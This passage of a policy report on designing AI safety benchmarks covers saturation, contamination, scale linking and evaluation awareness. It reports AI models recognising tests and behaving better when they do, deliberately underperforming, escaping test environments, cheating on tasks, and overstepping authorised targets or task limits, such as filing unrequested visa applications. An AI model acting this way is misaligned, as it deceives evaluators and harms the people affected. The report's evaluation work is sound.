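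A composite score also depends on its weights. Suppose system X refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while system Y refuses 90% and answers 97%. With equal weights, Y wins by 93.5 to 84.5. If refusing harmful requests counts for 80%, X wins by 93.2 to 91.4. Artificial Analysis also gives refusals more weight because it tests only harms that almost everyone condemns. That weighting is reasonable for chemical weapons but poor for questions about medicine, where a refusal can itself do harm.

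A mandatory benchmark should therefore produce a profile with a separate result for each hazard, as Gray Swan's tracker does. Any legal limits should apply to each severe hazard individually, so that a system's good results on hate speech can't make up for helping with a bioweapon. A profile needs more prompts than a single overall score. If a tester divides 1,000 prompts equally among twelve hazards, each gets about 83, and a failure rate of 5% has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. Comparing two equally safe systems on all twelve hazards, at the usual 5% error rate, would also produce at least one false difference about 46% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

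A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu, and the network's language exercise found that safeguards varied between languages. A bank's AI agent and a homework helper also need different tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from NIST, sets out a method for organisations to build assessments around their own needs.

These differences are a good reason to keep the common set of tests small. It could cover a few hazards that are unacceptable everywhere, in the main languages of each market. Regulators of banks or hospitals could add their own tests, and specialist agencies could add more detailed ones, such as DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI produced DualChem with the American centre CAISSI.

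Agents are harder to compare by standard tests than chatbots. A test with one prompt and one answer would not have revealed how OpenAI's agents worked together to leave their test environment. Gray Swan already measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. Testing institutes are still working out how to make such results comparable, so a law should start by requiring agent tests and the publication of their results, without setting a pass mark. The methods for testing chatbots for misuse are mature enough for a law to require a common test now.

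## How standard tests track safety over time

A regulator that runs the same safety test every year can see whether new systems fail less often than old ones, provided nothing else has changed. In practice, tests become too easy, their items leak, testers change the settings, and developers update products without announcing it. Newer models are also better at recognising when they are being tested. Any of these can change a score even when the system's safety stays the same.

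### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, is a well-documented case, although it measures capability rather than safety. When Epoch launched the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems, so a better model could solve only one more.

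The test also changed during those 14 months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If the errors in all 19 had made the grader reject correct answers, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version. The 5% and 97.6% scores therefore come from different versions of the test, though the corrections explain only a small part of the rise.

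Safety tests saturate when failures fall to almost zero, and three of HELM Safety's tests are already close to that point.

### Changed settings, leaked items and silent updates

Testers often have good reasons to change how they elicit a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens, because they increasingly ran out before finishing. Epoch reran only some recent, high-performing models, so the remaining older scores still come from the smaller budget.

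Suppose last year's model completes 20% of a set of tasks with the old budget and 30% with the new one. If this year's model completes 40% with the new budget, half of the apparent 20-point gain comes from the budget. A tester can correct for this by running at least one old model with both budgets.

Contamination happens when test items, or material very close to them, get into a model's training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and a model may have read about those flaws in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a second test set using flaws from June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39% on it while Sol scored 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit.

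Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a hacking test, but safer than it is on a test of refusals. Overestimating a model's safety is the worse mistake for an agency.

Evaluators can check for leaks by keeping some test problems from the developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it could not. A leak would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few problems, though, this check would catch only a large leak.

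Silent updates are harder to notice because the product keeps its name. OpenAI acknowledges that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the one it offers to software developers. Two testers could therefore publish different results for "GPT-5.6 Sol" and both be right. Some changes are also brief. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter users and began withdrawing it within days, so a yearly test would almost certainly have missed it.

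An agency should record the exact version it tests. It could also send the live product a small fixed set of prompts every day, and repeat the full test if the answers suddenly change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a tool for detecting changes in how models tend to behave. However, it describes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as the blind spot of any such tool that relies on behaviour.

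### Linking an old test to a new one

Once a test has saturated or leaked, the agency needs a harder one, but scores on the two tests can't be compared directly, since 50% on a hard test may be a better result than 90% on an easy one. Exam boards face the same problem when pupils sit different papers. They can solve it by reusing some questions from the old test in the new one, which lets them put both tests on the same scale.

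A simple model of this assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(d − a)),

where a is the system's ability and d is the difficulty of the items. On a safety test, success means a safe answer, and "ability" means how strongly the system tends to give one. When a equals d, the chance is 50%.

Suppose the old items have a difficulty of 0, and the agency includes some of them in its new test:

1. A new model passes 90% of the old items. Its ability is therefore ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2.
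2. The same model passes 50% of the new items, so their difficulty is also about 2.2.
3. Last year's model passed 50% of the old items, so its ability is 0. On the new items it should score 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2.2)), or about 10%.

The agency can now compare the two models even though last year's model was never given the new test. Each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so a model that is 2.2 units ahead has nine times the odds of success.

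Leaked items can distort this calculation. Suppose the new model would have passed only 70% of the old items if its developer had not trained it on them. Its true ability and the true difficulty of the new items would then both be about 0.85, but the agency records 2.2 for both. Any later model that passes half of the new items will also get an ability of 2.2 instead of 0.85, even if its developer never saw the leaked items.

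Testers could catch the mistake by running last year's model on the new items, because it would pass about 30% of them instead of the expected 10%. They can only do this if someone has kept the old model, so a law could require developers to keep retired models available to testers for a few years.

Safety tests have a further problem that exams mostly avoid. Developers rightly block jailbreaks once they become public. If a shared item uses one of those jailbreaks, new models will pass it even if they are no better at resisting unpublished attacks. The link then overstates the new models' safety, much as it would if the item had leaked.

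### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks to compare models over periods long enough for a single benchmark to saturate. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, because Epoch uses those tested on more than one to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty.

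Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the formula above with one addition, a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(slope × (d − a))).

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well but saturates sooner.

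Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives other models a range of plausible values. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the top or bottom provide little information about ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that the method can detect a sudden acceleration in progress. An agency could use this signal to decide when to test more often.

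The index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to IQ, where the size of a step depends on the statistical model. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. Some benchmarks are also trivial for people and hard for AI models, so a single scale of difficulty cannot fit both groups. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this by scoring each test-taker on four abilities instead of one.

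### Whether safety fits on a single scale

A single scale works if systems that do better on one test generally do better on the others. This is less true of safety, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to explain most of the differences between models. OpenAI's own results for two successive models also go in different directions:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
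|---|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target in a hacking test | 48.2% | 0.0% | Safer |
| Internal computer-use safety test (lower is better) | 22.0% | 2.4% | Safer |
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 12.2% | 4.2% | Safer |
| Success on ExploitGym's hacking tasks | 30.3% | 42.4% | More dangerous if misused |
| How easily monitors can follow its written reasoning | Easier | Harder | Harder to oversee |

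OpenAI attributes the last change partly to the new model's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

An average can stay the same while the risks change. If a system's failure rate falls from 4% to 1% on self-harm and rises from 4% to 7% on cybercrime, the average remains 4%, but an agency would want to know about both changes. It should therefore keep a separate linked series for each serious hazard. A combined index could still help the agency decide which models to examine first.

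### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The most thorough recent measurement is *EvalDetectBench* (2026), for which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. To get each model's best performance, they chose up to five questions for it from a list of 20, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need.

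Given a random test transcript and a random real one, a model that guessed would identify the test 50% of the time. The 12 models would do so 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google's models, for example, improved from 76% to 87%.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. However, the figures could be too low if a model answers dishonestly to hide its ability. The choice of transcripts also changed the rankings, because every model judged real conversations written by Claude more lifelike than those written by rival models. An agency that tracks evaluation awareness over time therefore has to keep its test of that awareness constant as well.

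*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes a study by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute of whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. The study used about 19 benchmarks, and another AI model read each model's written reasoning and flagged runs where the reasoning suggested the model might be in a test. About 3% to 6% of runs were flagged, and in those runs the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

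At most, this would raise the overall refusal rate by about 1.1 points (6% of 18). That is minor if a model fails 20% of the time but important if it fails 3% of the time. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect because, as Bharadwaj and Kirk point out, a model would often refuse the requests that look most like tests anyway. When they compared answers to the same question, the effect varied widely between stages of training.

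Their own study used OLMo, a family of models with published checkpoints from every stage of training. They ran 444 safety prompts eight times each at various stages. Mentions of testing were rare after the initial training on text, at about 1.2%. They rose by about half on average during later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. On the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, mentions at least doubled but remained less common than on the other benchmarks. OLMo's training differs considerably from that of frontier models, so the size of the rise may not carry over to them.

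Experiments that try to directly change a model's awareness of being tested have produced conflicting results. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight models in which adding or removing written remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers. Both results could be right if these remarks matter less than awareness the model doesn't put into writing. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos acted as though it knew about a test when its reasoning showed no sign of this.

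*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that models distorted information less and took fewer risky actions when told they were being tested, but they also deliberately underperformed slightly more often. An agency could therefore overestimate a model's good behaviour and underestimate its dangerous abilities, and both errors would make the model look safer than it is.

A falling failure rate is consequently ambiguous. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Then

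measured failure rate = real failure rate × (1 − share of tests recognised).

Suppose models pass every test they recognise as a test. If last year's model fails 10% of the time in real use and recognises 20% of tests, its measured failure rate will be 8%. If its successor fails just as often in real use but recognises 60% of tests, its measured rate will be 4%. The agency would report that failures had halved, although the rate in real use had not changed.

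An agency should publish an estimate of the model's awareness of being tested next to each failure rate, as Li and colleagues also recommend for safety tests in general. It should treat a lower failure rate as an improvement only if awareness has not risen, or if failures have also become rarer in real use. In some cases it should give no result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

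Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its internal activity so that it behaves in tests as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment in which this worked on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. It may work less well on a model that learned to recognise tests by itself.

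### Published series of safety measurements

Few organisations have measured the safety of successive models in the same way for long. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Most of the areas it names, such as cyber, chemistry and biology, concern what the systems can do, but it also covers safeguards.

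The clearest safety trend in the AI Security Institute's tests is the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system the institute tested still had some weakness, and protection varied between companies.

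Measuring how long an attack takes helps avoid saturation, because the time can keep rising after a pass rate has reached its limit. But the time depends on the attackers' skill as well as the model. If the institute's experts improve with practice, the figures will understate the progress in safeguards. Several hours of work is also little protection against a criminal who could sell the jailbreak, and anyone who obtains it can use it in seconds.

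The AI Security Institute also tracks how far models with public weights lag behind closed ones in hacking skill. Through most of 2025 it measured a gap of six to ten months. The more recent GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Although the gap measures capability, safety policymakers can use it to estimate how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with a given hacking skill and no safeguards. The measure stays fairly reliable when tests change, as long as the institute gives both kinds of model the same ones.

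The AI Security Institute's new test results may also be hard to compare with its older ones. The agents it tested for hacking had internet access, as a real attacker would, and in a few runs they acted against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. These precautions were sensible, but a model with restricted internet access may score lower than an equally skilled one did in 2025. To measure the difference, the institute would need to rerun some older models under the new rules.

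### Renewing a test with incidents

Incident reports are a good source of new test items because they describe failures that existing tests missed. For example, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

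OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and the first new model scored at or near the maximum, so the test can measure little further improvement. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the model has become more careful in general or only in situations that resemble the break-in. An agency needs to test several versions of each incident to find out.

For example, an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications after its practice form failed to load. A tester could recreate the task with a broken practice form and a simulated government website, and pass any model that stopped or asked for help. Other versions could replace the visa form with a bank transfer or a prescription, so that a model would gain little from having learned about the visa case in training. The tester should also run the original model on the test. If it never repeats the mistake, the test probably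 leaves out something that caused the mistake. This is one reason for incident reports to include the full instructions and a list of tools.

Rerunning the original model also prevents a statistical error. Suppose an agency builds 100 test items from one model's incidents, and the model would fail each item 30% of the time. If the agency treated the incidents as a 100% failure rate, an equally safe successor would appear to have improved by 70 percentage points.

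Adding new items keeps a test relevant but makes its scores harder to compare with earlier years. The usual compromise is to keep a fixed core and change the rest. For example, an agency with a 1,000-item test could keep 300 items secret and unchanged for several years and replace a third of the other 700 every year, partly with items based on incidents. It could then use the core to track the trend and the full test to see how systems handle the latest problems. The agency should publish both results, since a model may improve on the core while failing many of the new items.

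A core that is too small makes a poor link. If a model passes 90% of 50 core items, sampling error alone gives a plausible ability range of 1.5 to 4.1. With 300 items, the range narrows to 1.9 to 2.6. But a larger core gives developers more chances to learn its items, and more of it will go out of date. For example, a core written for chatbots would contain nothing about agents that break into other companies' servers.

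The agency should therefore prepare the next core set of test items well before the old one saturates. If it runs both sets for at least a year while the best systems still fail a fair share of the old items, it can link their scores reliably. If it waits until the best model passes 40 of 41 old items, a single lucky answer could shift the whole new scale.
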